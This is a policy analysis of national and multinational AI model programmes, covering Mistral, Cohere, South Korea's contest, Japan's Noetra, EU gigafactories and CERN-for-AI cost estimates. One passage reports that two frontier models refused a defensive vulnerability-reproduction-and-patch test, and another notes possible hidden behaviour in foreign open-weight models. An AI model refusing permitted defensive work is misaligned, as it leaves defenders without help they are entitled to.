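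Countries that rely on American models would face less risk if Washington had options short of closing a model worldwide, as Rasser (2026) proposes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Allies could ask Washington to promise advance notice, time to move to another model, and exemptions for hospitals and power companies. The United States could ignore these promises in a real crisis, but they would make accidental or careless disruption less likely.

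Countries that import models can themselves keep their data and test questions at home, and decide which services must continue if the main model becomes unavailable. For those services, they would need a second model already running, enough chips to handle the work, and staff who have practised the switch. A country that has only downloaded the weights would have to arrange all of this during the emergency.

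## What have national model programmes achieved?

Even a country that runs a downloaded model on its own servers still depends on the model's developer for newer versions. Several governments have therefore funded their own models or backed a domestic company that builds them. None of these programmes has yet produced a frontier model, but most also had other aims, such as serving a local language, giving ministries software they can trust or keeping researchers in the country. Some have done better on these.

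### How far behind are the models?

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. Version 5, launched in October 2026, draws 60% of the score from tests with unpublished questions or answers, so developers have less opportunity to train for them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at launch, with 58. The two best models whose weights anyone could download, both Chinese, scored 32. In November, Artificial Analysis gave a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, a score of 65.

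Large 4, the latest model from the French company Mistral, scored 26 (Maier, 2026, *Le Chonk on the Scales*). In early October, *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported that it ranked best among models from outside the United States and China. The index has no natural unit, so a score of 26 against 65 does not mean that Large 4 is 40% as capable. A more useful comparison is with Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, which scored 36.

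Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. A preview of Large 4 scored 38 on version 4.3.2, and the finished model scored 26 on version 5.0.1 even though Mistral had improved it. The best South Korean score, 47, comes from a version older than both of these, so it does not show that the Korean model is better than Mistral's.

| | Mistral (France) | Cohere (Canada) | National model project (South Korea) | Noetra (Japan) |
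|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | €3 billion raised in September 2026 | Private capital and C$240 million in federal support | Chips worth about 120 billion won ($89 million) for half a year | About $6 billion planned |
| Chips | 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell for Large 4 | Nvidia, partly through an American cloud company | About 1,000 Nvidia B200 for each team | About 27,500 Nvidia Rubin, from June 2028 |
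| Ownership | Private, with European and foreign investors | Private | Private companies using state-funded chips | 44 companies and organisations |
| Best model | Large 4 | Command series | Motif 3, since dropped from the project | None yet |
| Index score | 26, against 65 for the leader | No score on the same version | 31 to 47 on an older version | No model to test |

All four rely on Nvidia. They differ more in who owns the model and in what the government gets for its money.

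### Mistral and Cohere

Three researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Its September 2026 funding round valued it at more than €21 billion and included South Korea's Samsung, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). The Dutch lithography company ASML had become its largest shareholder a year earlier.

Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in its own European data centres, which took about two months. If each of the 3,800 chips sustained 10^15 operations a second, a rough but reasonable guess, the total comes to

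3,800 × 10^15 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

Mistral has built a large modern model with its own staff and on its own premises. The computing power used to train it was twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a fifth of California's threshold for a frontier model, far less than the leaders use.

Brookings sees Mistral's reliance on Nvidia and Microsoft as a sign of how hard it is for a European developer to operate independently. Mistral also now hosts other developers' models and sells computing capacity, which Brookings attributes to the same difficulty. A more favourable interpretation is that this business brings in money for training. The dependence on American hardware affects Mistral's future models more than its existing ones, because an export ban could stop the company from buying new chips but would not disable those it already owns.

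Mistral's best results are in cybersecurity. Large 4 scored 82% on a test in which a model must reproduce a real software flaw and then patch it, the highest score of any model. But Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused to do the task, so the result partly measures whether a model will attempt it. A model that will can still be valuable to defenders. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, describes Mistral's pitch to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. They can download the weights and use them commercially, though anyone selling the model as a service needs a separate licence.

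Canada has a similar company in Cohere, which former Google researchers founded in Toronto in 2019. It concentrates on models that businesses and governments can run privately, including some that need only a couple of chips. In December 2024 the federal government promised it C$240 million towards computing power, but Cohere planned to get that power from a Canadian data centre run by CoreWeave, an American company.

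Cohere has since linked up with Aleph Alpha, once Germany's main hope for a rival to OpenAI. In 2024, Aleph Alpha had shifted from large general-purpose models to selling software that helps companies and public bodies use AI. The link strengthens Cohere's position with German customers but does little to close the gap in computing power. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) counts the two as one organisation and judges that neither it nor Mistral has come close to the frontier.

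Backing Cohere is a small part of Canada's policy. *AI for All*, the national strategy published in June 2026, aims to protect Canadians from harm, spread the use of AI, build Canadian-controlled infrastructure and help domestic firms grow. *Canada's AI Playbook*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, contrasts the C$2 billion the federal government has committed to computing power with the C$13 billion Meta plans to spend on one data centre in Alberta. Canadian-owned computing power would be harder for a foreign government to restrict, but it would probably cost more than renting from large American companies and would use money that could otherwise help firms adopt AI. Critics object that the strategy is largely voluntary and puts nobody in charge of coordinating national security.

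### South Korea's competition

South Korea launched its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project in June 2025 as an elimination contest. The government chose five teams, gave them chips and data, and set them a target of reaching at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. It dropped two teams in January 2026, including one led by Naver, the country's largest internet company, and admitted a start-up, Motif Technologies, to fill a vacant place.

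In August, Motif's model scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, tenth in the world at the time. According to the Korean news site iNews24, Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom scored 35, and LG, which had done best on benchmarks in the first round, scored 31. The ministry then eliminated Motif. The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points. Another 15 came from a Korean benchmark, 35 from experts and 25 from users, and Motif did worse on usability, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026).

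This makes more sense if the aim was to get Korean companies and ministries using Korean models than if it was to reach the frontier. Motif required written permission for any commercial use. LG and SK Telecom let anyone use, modify and redistribute their models, according to *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (서, 2026). Motif's model also had fewer than half as many parameters as either of theirs, so size did not determine the scores. Some people suspected that developers had tuned their models to the tests, but Artificial Analysis found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

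The project has been cheap. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026) puts the government's chip support for the second half of 2026 at 40 billion won, or about $30 million, for each of the three remaining teams. A thousand chips for six months is 6,000 chip-months, which must cover both experiments and the final training run. Mistral used about 7,600 chip-months on Large 4 alone.

LG has since made some progress. It reported in November that its K-EXAONE 2.5 scored 74.6 on an office-automation test, against 74.9 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and slightly beat it on a software test. These are LG's own measurements (황, 2026, *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상*). Even if they hold up generally, they would only put LG's model level with DeepSeek's, which scored 32 when the leader scored 58.

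The government has largely accepted that the contest will not reach its original target. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which appeared in April, convinced officials and companies that competition had entered a different phase. In October they announced a separate frontier project, to begin in March 2027, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state investment that private companies must match. Provisionally, 3.9 trillion won would go to 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won to training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The state would take equity rather than give grants, so taxpayers would share in any profits.

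Ten thousand Rubin chips would make a real difference, because they could complete 10^26 operations in about two months even if each did only twice as much work as the chips in the estimate for Mistral. But the stated goal is to compete with the leading Chinese open models, which is much less ambitious than reaching 95% of the frontier. The project is also a fairly small part of South Korea's spending. Stan (2026), in *'We will invest 21.3 trillion won'*, reports that the government plans to spend another 21.3 trillion won on AI, chips and data centres in 2027.

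The future of the first project is unclear. Its two finalists, due in February, may join the frontier project or keep adapting their own models for particular industries. In *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026), science minister Bae Kyung-hoon argues that industry often needs AI chosen for cost, speed and security rather than the largest possible model. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and ministries to prefer the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave the older project with few users. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to decide first what the new model is for and how long it will take.

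### Japan's bet on robots

Japan is backing a single consortium rather than holding a contest. On 30 June 2026, its economy ministry selected Noetra, a company set up under SoftBank's leadership, for about ¥390 billion (roughly $2.5 billion) of support in the current fiscal year, according to TechNews' *打造國產 AI 日本政府將金援軟銀「AI 專案」* (2026). Sony, NEC and Honda are also core members. Noetra's chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, calls the company a "last chance" for Japan (Stan, 2026, *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*).

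Noetra is building models for robots and other machines. It plans to start with a reasoning model that is strong in Japanese, followed by a model that handles text, images, video and sound by fiscal 2028. By fiscal 2030, it plans to produce one that understands physical space well enough to work in the real world. Japan's manufacturers have decades of factory-floor data that American software companies cannot easily get. Rival manufacturers may be reluctant to share this data, but Brookings describes methods that let a common model learn from each company's data without it leaving the factory.

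Noetra's main weakness is timing. Construction of its computing centre begins in April 2027, and the centre should start operating in June 2028, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). If the AI computing capacity the world adds each year keeps doubling every nine months, it will be about six times as large by then as when Noetra announced the plan. Noetra will use other Japanese providers' computers until its own are ready. China is also a strong competitor in robotics, accounting for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so Noetra's best customers may be hospitals, railways and power companies that do not want a Chinese system, whatever its price.

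### The Gulf, India and Switzerland

The Gulf states have plenty of money and energy but started with few researchers. Falcon, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, briefly led a popular ranking of open models in 2023. K2 Think, released in Abu Dhabi in 2025, started from a model by China's Alibaba, which made it much cheaper to build but less independent. Saudi Arabia's state-owned Humain has an Arabic model called ALLaM. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia now put more emphasis on hosting data centres. In November 2025 the United States approved sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to Humain and G42, an Emirati AI company. That is about nine times as many as Mistral used for Large 4, though much of the computing power will serve foreign customers.

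India approved a five-year AI programme worth about $1.25 billion in 2024, and much of the money subsidises chip rental for start-ups and universities. One of the start-ups, Sarvam AI, adapted a Mistral model in 2025 and then trained its own models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, which it presented in February 2026. These models are small by current standards, but they are meant to work in India's many languages, often by voice, at prices people on low incomes can afford. The programme's success will depend more on how many people use the models than on how well they score on tests of university-level science.

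Switzerland's Apertus is a public project by two technical universities and the national supercomputing centre. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training took about 6 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of thumb, which is under even the EU's threshold. On its release in September 2025, it performed about as well as good open models from the year before. Its training data covers more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh. The developers published the data and methods along with the weights, which almost no commercial company does, so researchers can study how the training data affected the model, which they cannot do with most more capable models.

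### Europe's gigafactories

The European Commission is trying to supply computing power rather than a particular model. In February 2025 it announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. It did not open the main tender until 30 July 2026. The tender offers up to €10 billion for up to seven sites, about half from the EU and the rest from national governments. The Commission hopes to attract at least €20 billion from private investors.

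Brookings says the public commitment shrank over those 18 months. That is somewhat harsh, because the Commission had always planned to involve private companies, and the new total of €30 billion is larger than the original €20 billion. But it still looks like too little for seven sites, since each would get only about €4.3 billion ($5 billion). Leicht estimates that a large buildout would cost very roughly $95,000 a chip, including the data centre. At that price, the money would buy about 53,000 chips per site, roughly half the number in the original plan. Concentrating it on three or four sites would fix this, but would disappoint more governments. Member states already compete over where the computers should go, whose companies should run them and who should pay.

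The EU has delivered more at a smaller scale. Jupiter, a public supercomputer that opened in Germany in September 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, six times as many as Mistral used for Large 4. But AI developers share it with climate scientists, physicists and others. A European start-up can get time on such a machine to train a specialised model, but would struggle to reserve most of it for months at a time. Newer plans such as the European Frontier AI Initiative and an alliance between Canada and the EU aim for closer cooperation on AI itself.

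### Did the programmes meet their own aims?

South Korea set the clearest target for reaching the frontier, 95% of the leading score, and has missed it. Meeting the target in November would have required a score of about 62 on the Intelligence Index, nearly twice what the best downloadable Chinese models had scored when the project began. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker who leans towards the opposition, complained that American and Chinese AI was already advancing then, so the government should have expected the target to rise. Tying the target to other developers' progress also makes it hard to plan a budget.

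The evidence on local languages is discouraging for large countries. Researchers at Seoul National University tested models on 9,396 questions in Korean, covering science, mathematics, emotions, common sense, literature and following instructions. Foreign models came first in all seven categories, according to 서 (2026), in *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*. Their lead was under 4 percentage points in basic science but almost 24 in common sense. The best model at following instructions was Google's Gemma 4, which a Korean ministry could download.

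That study shows that a foreign developer can serve Korean well without Korea's help. It does not show how the newer national models would perform, because the Korean models it tested were older, such as LG's EXAONE 4.0, and mostly much smaller than the leading foreign models. Korean also has tens of millions of speakers and a great deal of text online. Romansh has perhaps 60,000 speakers, so companies have little commercial reason to improve their models in it, and public money can make more difference. For many languages, paying for good data and tests that every developer can use might help speakers more than training a separate model.

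Mistral's strongest claim to success is in secure government use. A ministry can run Large 4 on its own servers under European law, and its staff can call the developer in Paris when something goes wrong. France's armed forces ministry made a framework agreement with the company that gives the military access to its models. A Chinese open-weight model would score higher and would also keep working if a foreign government objected, but security officials could not easily rule out hidden behaviour in it. They may therefore be sensible to buy a somewhat weaker model from a trusted supplier. This does not justify making every school and tax office use the same model, because the argument applies only to sensitive work.

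It is too early to judge the industrial models, because Noetra has released nothing and South Korea turned its first project towards industry only this autumn. The best sign so far is ordinary commercial use. SK Telecom has deployed its model widely, and Upstage has worked with the Daum internet portal and FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer. To judge such models fairly, a factory or hospital would have to compare them with a foreign model adapted using the same data. If a Korean or Japanese model beats an unadapted American one, its advantage may come entirely from the data.

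Keeping talent is the hardest aim to measure, since nobody knows who would have left without the programme. Governments fear a repeat of what happened in Canada, where researchers in Toronto and Montreal did much of the early work on modern AI, but American companies bought their start-ups, hired their students and made most of the money. People in the Korean industry credit the national contest with enlarging the pool of skilled researchers. But the contest also stigmatised the companies it eliminated, as the vice-minister in charge admitted, and that might drive away some of the people it was meant to keep. Funding several teams to work on different problems would carry less of this risk than a public knockout contest.

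### The case for fast followers

Supporters of these programmes increasingly say that a country needs a fast follower, a developer that aims to stay a fixed, short time behind the frontier at lower cost. Most work does not need the best model, and a follower can skip many of the leaders' failed experiments.

Waiting also makes the final training run cheaper. The leading run becomes about 2.4 times as expensive each year, so a developer that spends what the leaders were spending t years ago pays

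F / 2.4^t

where F is the cost of today's leading run. If F is $1.5 billion, a developer six months behind would pay about $970 million, one a year behind $625 million and one two years behind $260 million. Cheaper chips and better methods would reduce these figures further. Even so, following closely costs a lot, and the bill grows every year, because the follower has to keep pace with leaders who are spending more.

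Chinese developers are already fast followers and give away many of their models, which weakens the commercial case for a national fast follower, as Brookings accepts. A national developer would have to rely on customers who care where a model comes from, and Leicht doubts that being second-best is a good business. Even xAI, which has far more computing power than any European developer, has rented capacity to Anthropic.

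The gap between the followers and the leader also depends on the test. On the previous version of the Intelligence Index, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. On version 5, which has harder tests in coding and science, the gap was 12 points, and the model in second place was a Chinese one whose weights were not yet available. A government relying on the older figure would have thought its fallback was much closer to the frontier than it was.

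Leicht's main objection is that a fast follower helps least when access to frontier models is locked down, which is when a country would need it most. *The Moonshot*, written just after the June 2026 cut-off, accepts that fast followers are enough if frontier models turn out not to matter so much. But if the best models give a decisive economic and military advantage, and Washington cannot be trusted to share them, a country that is a year behind is at the mercy of those ahead. Leicht puts the cost of real parity at about $500 billion over four years, and regards claims to achieve full independence for less in that situation as "sovereignty theatre".

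Followers learn from published research, from using the leaders' products and sometimes from training models on their output. They also buy the same chips. If the United States restricted all of these in a lockdown, even a close follower would fall further behind.

The objection is strongest for military and cyber work, where a country's opponents may have a better model, and weaker for ordinary services. A hospital that loses access to its American model can still summarise patients' records with last year's Mistral model, even if hospitals abroad use better ones, and would be much worse off with no model. A model that trails the frontier is therefore worth having as insurance for such services, provided the government funds it for that purpose and does not rely on it to defend the power grid against attackers with a frontier model.

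## Could several countries build a frontier model together?

No national programme outside the United States and China has produced a frontier model, and the cost of catching up rises every year. Several countries could split that cost. Abecassis and colleagues think such a partnership is feasible and is the only affordable way to reach the frontier without depending on a foreign power. Leicht thinks it might work, but that governments will almost certainly refuse to do what it would require.

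### Different projects under one name

Many people call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 to build particle accelerators that none of them could afford alone. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 proposals for a CERN for AI, which differ considerably in what the project would do.

A catch-up laboratory would use pooled money and chips to build models as good as the American ones. Holger Hoos, an AI researcher at RWTH Aachen University and one of the people behind the *Blueprint*, has campaigned for a European version since 2018 through CLAIRE, a network of AI laboratories. The European laboratory would have one central site with computing power on the scale of Google's, linked to research centres across Europe. Researchers would spend time at the central site and take what they learned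 home. Hoos wants the laboratory to catch up and also to develop AI that people can trust.

A safety research centre would study how to make AI reliable and would not have to compete with OpenAI. LawZero, a non-profit that the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, is a small existing example. Canada and Germany have announced that they will invest in it, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's international AI partnerships* (2026).

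Other proposals would merge existing laboratories. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed that a single multinational consortium develop the most advanced AI and that governments ban everyone else from doing so. Middle powers could not start that project themselves, because it would need American and Chinese consent. But they could merge companies such as Mistral and Cohere, much as Airbus brought together rival European aircraft makers.

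CERN's rules would suit a safety centre much better than a laboratory trying to catch up with frontier developers. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. Much safety research could follow the same rules, but a frontier developer that published its methods would help its competitors. Some members would also want a frontier model partly for defence, which the ban on military work would rule out.

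### A design for a European laboratory

Juijn, Pataki and colleagues published a detailed European design, *CERN for AI*, for CFG in 2024. They found that earlier proposals had price tags of €25 billion to €110 billion, and put their own at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. The itemised budget comes to €31.5 billion:

- €13 billion for 200,000 Nvidia GB200 units, each containing two AI chips
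- €5 billion for the connections between them
- €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure
- €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff
- €1.5 billion for energy
- €1 billion for other operating costs

The laboratory would run three to ten research programmes on neglected ideas, such as systems with mathematically provable limits on their behaviour and tools for finding out what happens inside a model. It would not try to beat American companies at their own approach, though it could still train large models to gain experience and earn money. Most of the researchers would work in one place. The chips would be on at most five campuses, because large training runs slow down when chips are far apart.

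This concentration would be politically difficult, since each country that pays will want something built at home. Juijn and colleagues cite a project in which 16 EU countries share less than €100 million to train models in their own languages. They also argue that a large investment is safer than it looks, because the laboratory could rent out its computers if the research failed. Renting them out would recover only part of the money, as AI chips lose value quickly.

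CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, a follow-up from January 2025, sets out how the institution could work. Some programme directors would fund outside researchers, as the American defence research agency DARPA does, while in-house teams would handle secret work and large models. The institution would be an EU joint undertaking, a legal form that can include private partners. Its first members would be the EU, its close neighbours, and research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

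### Europe's first attempt

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes it as a way to pool public computing capacity and private investment in a new laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory will work on frontier models, has over €1 billion in initial funding and should start operating in the second quarter of 2027.

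EFAI appears to be the European Frontier AI Initiative under a new name. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* reported that the earlier initiative was planning a non-profit laboratory. Its first priorities included AI agents, robotics and "world models", which predict how physical surroundings will change.

EFAI's budget is far too small to reach the frontier in the usual way. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, or about $185 million a year, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). A single leading training run in 2026 costs between $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. Free time on public supercomputers will help. If EFAI had half of Germany's Jupiter supercomputer all year, it would have about 12,000 chips, three times as many as Mistral used for Large 4. That would be enough to train a similar model and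 do a good deal of research.

Leicht complained in June, before the launch, that EU institutions announce lofty goals and then turn them into underfunded basic research that will produce results too late. EFAI might succeed with a new approach that needs much less computing power, but a company with far more chips would have a better chance of finding that approach first. If EFAI found it and published the results, American companies could scale it up faster. The laboratory is easier to justify as a way to train researchers and keep them in Europe.

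### The case for pooling

Abecassis and colleagues compare four ways to get frontier AI: importing closed models, adopting open ones, backing national champions and forming a multinational partnership. In their comparison, only the partnership does well on performance, sovereignty and cost. This is somewhat unfair, because they judge the first three largely by their present results and the partnership by what it would achieve if it succeeded.

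They project the cost of the leading training run and the leading compute cluster, in billions of dollars, as follows:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading compute cluster | 3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

The first row starts from Epoch AI's estimate of $480 million for xAI's Grok 4, which includes hardware and electricity but not staff, and multiplies it by 2.4 each year. The second row starts from the $3 billion of hardware that xAI bought for Grok 3 and multiplies it by 1.9 each year. If training costs instead tripled each year, the 2028 run would cost about $13 billion, twice the projection. The *Blueprint* cites higher forecasts, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of $5 billion to $10 billion for a single run by 2026.

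**Compute.** The partnership would start with existing public supercomputers, then use five European gigafactories, which Abecassis and colleagues expected to supply more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. Most now look unable to meet that date, because the European Commission opened its call for seven sites only in July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026).

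Without the gigafactories, pooling would still make one large training run possible. In October 2025 the six G7 members other than the United States had 79,000 H100 equivalents in known clusters. If each did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum, then in 100 days they would complete

79,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 8.6 million seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 operations

This is well over California's threshold for a frontier model and about 13 times the compute used for Large 4. But other people already use those chips, and the final training run is a small part of what a developer needs. The chips are also spread across countries. Researchers can train one model across distant sites, and France and Britain have worked together on methods for this, but the *Blueprint* accepts that concentrated computing power performs better.

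**Talent.** The *Blueprint* claims that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers have ties to countries other than the United States and China. The figure is based on a Google Scholar list of people who label their field "machine learning". It counts researchers from any other country, including countries such as Iran and Russia that might never join the partnership.

The figure is also less surprising than it sounds, because almost 80% of the world's population comes from outside the United States and China. Citation counts favour older researchers, and a list of famous scientists leaves out most of the engineers who know how to run a large training job. The figure shows that talented people come from many countries, which makes recruitment possible, but it is little help in estimating how many would move.

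Abecassis and colleagues are probably right that money alone will not attract enough leading researchers. They attribute Meta's difficulty in reaching the frontier partly to a lack of them, despite its abundant chips and data. They hope that researchers who distrust secretive companies would prefer a project with democratic oversight and a serious commitment to safety. Some surely would, but they would also want to know that the project had enough chips.

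Pooling would help least with data. Members could persuade domestic companies to license their data. They could also save money by sharing the cost of having experts label data, but American developers can pay experts in the same countries for the same work.

### What parity would cost

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht estimates what a coalition would have to spend over four years to build a frontier developer. These are rough guesses, and Leicht admits that the figures for chips and data centres could be far off.

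| Item | Billions of dollars | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Buyouts | 25 | About half of the coalition's existing AI companies |
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, in fairly secure buildings |
| Rented compute | 25 | Computing power until the new data centres open |
| Energy | 13 | $3 billion of electricity and $10 billion of grid and power-plant work |
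| Staff | 65 | Founders, senior researchers and about 3,000 technical staff |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 | Access to American coding agents for 18 months |
| Political compensation | 80 | Payments to households, industries and regions that might oppose the project |
| **Total** | **486–511** | |

Chips account for most of the total cost. Leicht assumes the project needs about as many chips as one major American laboratory has already scheduled. The project would have fewer customers than that laboratory but would need more computing power for research. Leicht's price of roughly $95,000 a chip is higher than the largest American companies pay, because the coalition would be an inexperienced buyer in a crowded market.

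Two of the smaller items look low. The $25 billion for buyouts is only slightly more than the value of Mistral alone, which its September 2026 funding round put at about $24 billion. Leicht's $3 billion for electricity would cover less than a year at full power, since running 5.5 gigawatts of data centres for a year would cost about €3.4 billion at €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, the price in CFG's design. The rental figure is easier to defend, because it would pay for 20 months at the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays to rent a large cluster from xAI.

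Leicht's staff budget is probably too high in places. Its categories add up to $62.5 billion rather than $65 billion. It allots $10 billion to 150 senior researchers, but paying them the stated $5 million to $8 million a year each would cost only $3 billion to $4.8 billion over four years. The largest category is $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff, or about $3.3 million each per year, whereas CFG's design allowed €500,000 each for the same number of people. Leicht reasons that the project would have to pay in cash what American companies pay in shares, plus at least $10 billion to replace shares that recruits would give up by leaving.

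None of these corrections changes the overall scale. Spread over four years, $500 billion is $125 billion a year, or about half a per cent of the combined GDP of the EU, Canada and Australia. Rich countries can raise that much. Germany alone agreed in 2025 to borrow €500 billion for infrastructure, though over twelve years. But voters might not accept spending this much on a technology that many of them dislike, with no guarantee that the project would succeed.

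### Why the estimates are so far apart

Leicht's total is more than 20 times the cost of the largest cluster in the *Blueprint*'s projections, mainly because the two estimates cover different things. The *Blueprint* estimates the cost of one training run and one cluster, not a developer's annual budget. It says a continuing programme would need several runs, many experiments and tens of billions of dollars in infrastructure, but does not give a total.

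Its four projected runs add up to about $11 billion. In 2024, OpenAI spent roughly ten times as much on all research computing as on the final training of the models it released. At the same ratio, four years of research computing would cost about $110 billion. Leicht also counts computing power for AI agents that would do much of the laboratory's programming, and for the stages of training after a model's initial run, which have become much more expensive since 2025. At Leicht's price per chip, the *Blueprint*'s $20.6 billion cluster would contain about 215,000 chips, a fourteenth of the number in *The Moonshot*.

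Another $173 billion goes on things that the *Blueprint* does not price at all, namely buyouts, staff, foreign AI agents and political compensation.

Leicht's total is closer to the cost of keeping up with an American laboratory, while the *Blueprint*'s figures are closer to the cost of matching it once. But Leicht may overestimate what a late entrant needs. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the Americans with far less combined computing power. However, they have done so by quickly following American advances, and Leicht wants a model that would still be competitive if Washington cut off access to the frontier.

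Abecassis and colleagues argue that even a failed attempt would be useful because it would leave behind researchers, data, computing infrastructure and public bodies that understand AI. Leicht replies that a coalition that misses the frontier gets only a "subsidy-chasing fast-follower", and should not start unless it can afford the whole project. Both can be right, since a failed attempt would have these benefits, but countries could have got most of them for much less than $500 billion.

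### Who would join and who would be in charge?

Leicht's starting coalition is the EU, Canada and Australia. The EU would provide most of the money, Canada would provide researchers, and both Canada and Australia would provide sites for data centres. Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later. They have much that the project needs, including DeepMind's researchers and South Korea's memory chips, but Leicht doubts that they would risk their security ties with the United States. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access without getting a vote.

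The EU may be too large to act as one member. EFAI began with seven of the EU's 27 countries, which is probably a more practical way to start but leaves fewer governments to share the cost.

All the main designs try to keep governments out of daily decisions. In Leicht's version, a small group of founders would run the project like a private company. Each country would appoint a senior politician as its "project czar", with a team to explain the laboratory and the government to each other. CFG would give final control to a board of member countries. Two boards of independent experts would check that research fit the institution's mission and that the institution scaled up and released its systems responsibly.

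The difficult decisions are about what happens to a finished model. If it were very good at finding software flaws, one member might want it for its armed forces, another to sell it and a third to keep it locked away. The *Blueprint* leaves the founding members to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. Members would do better to agree on this before spending the money, because a government that cannot use the model as planned has little reason to keep paying.

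CERN's voting rules would be hard to copy. Its members pay roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote. Germany might accept that for particle physics, but would probably want more influence over a project if it were contributing $100 billion. Contributions in kind, another common compromise, have caused problems at ITER, the international fusion reactor in France. Its members supply many of the parts so that each country's industry gets some of the work, but the parts have not always arrived on time or fitted together. The project once aimed to start its machine in 2016 and now expects to begin research operations in 2034. The *Blueprint* also proposes contributions in kind, which would be safer for data or computing time than for parts of a data centre.

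Airbus is a more encouraging precedent, since it turned weak national companies into a serious competitor to Boeing, but this took a long time. France, West Germany and Britain agreed to develop the A300 in 1967, the aircraft entered service in 1974, and Airbus did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. A late entrant can still succeed with an airliner because it can stay in production for decades, as the A300 did, whereas Leicht expects a new frontier model to keep its value for about three months.

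### How would the coalition stop members from leaving?

The United States could try to break up the coalition by making its members separate offers. Leicht imagines Washington promising Britain large data centres and an exemption from export controls. A member would have a purely practical reason to stay if

p × V > R + O

where p is the chance that the project succeeds, V what success would be worth to that member, R what it still has to pay and O the value of the offer to leave. This assumes that a country that leaves loses its whole stake.

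Suppose a country has promised $40 billion, success would be worth $200 billion to it, and the chance of success is 30%. Its stake is worth $60 billion on average. If it has not yet paid anything, an offer of just over $20 billion would persuade it to leave. If it has already paid $30 billion, the offer would have to exceed $50 billion.

One departure can also cause others. If losing a member cut the chance of success to 15%, the stake would be worth only $30 billion. A country that still owed $40 billion would then leave even if no one made it an offer, while one that owed $10 billion would stay unless someone offered it more than $20 billion.

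This is why Leicht wants members to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure irrevocably at the start. They would own shares in the laboratory and lose them if they left early. But large upfront payments make it harder to persuade countries to join. Parliaments also dislike binding their successors, although the EU's seven-year budgets show that European governments can sometimes do it.

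Airbus survived the British government's withdrawal in 1969. The British company Hawker Siddeley stayed on to make the wings, with West German financial help, and Britain rejoined ten years later with a 20% share. An AI coalition could similarly sign contracts directly with the laboratories, data-centre companies and researchers it most needed, so they could carry on if their government left.

### Dependence on American chips

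A joint model would let its members stop relying on American models, but they would still need American hardware. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that getting enough computing power means, in practice, getting American-designed chips, and that their plan assumes this access will continue. Their claim that a partnership would protect sovereignty is only partly right because, like Mistral, its members could not be sure of getting the chips for their next model.

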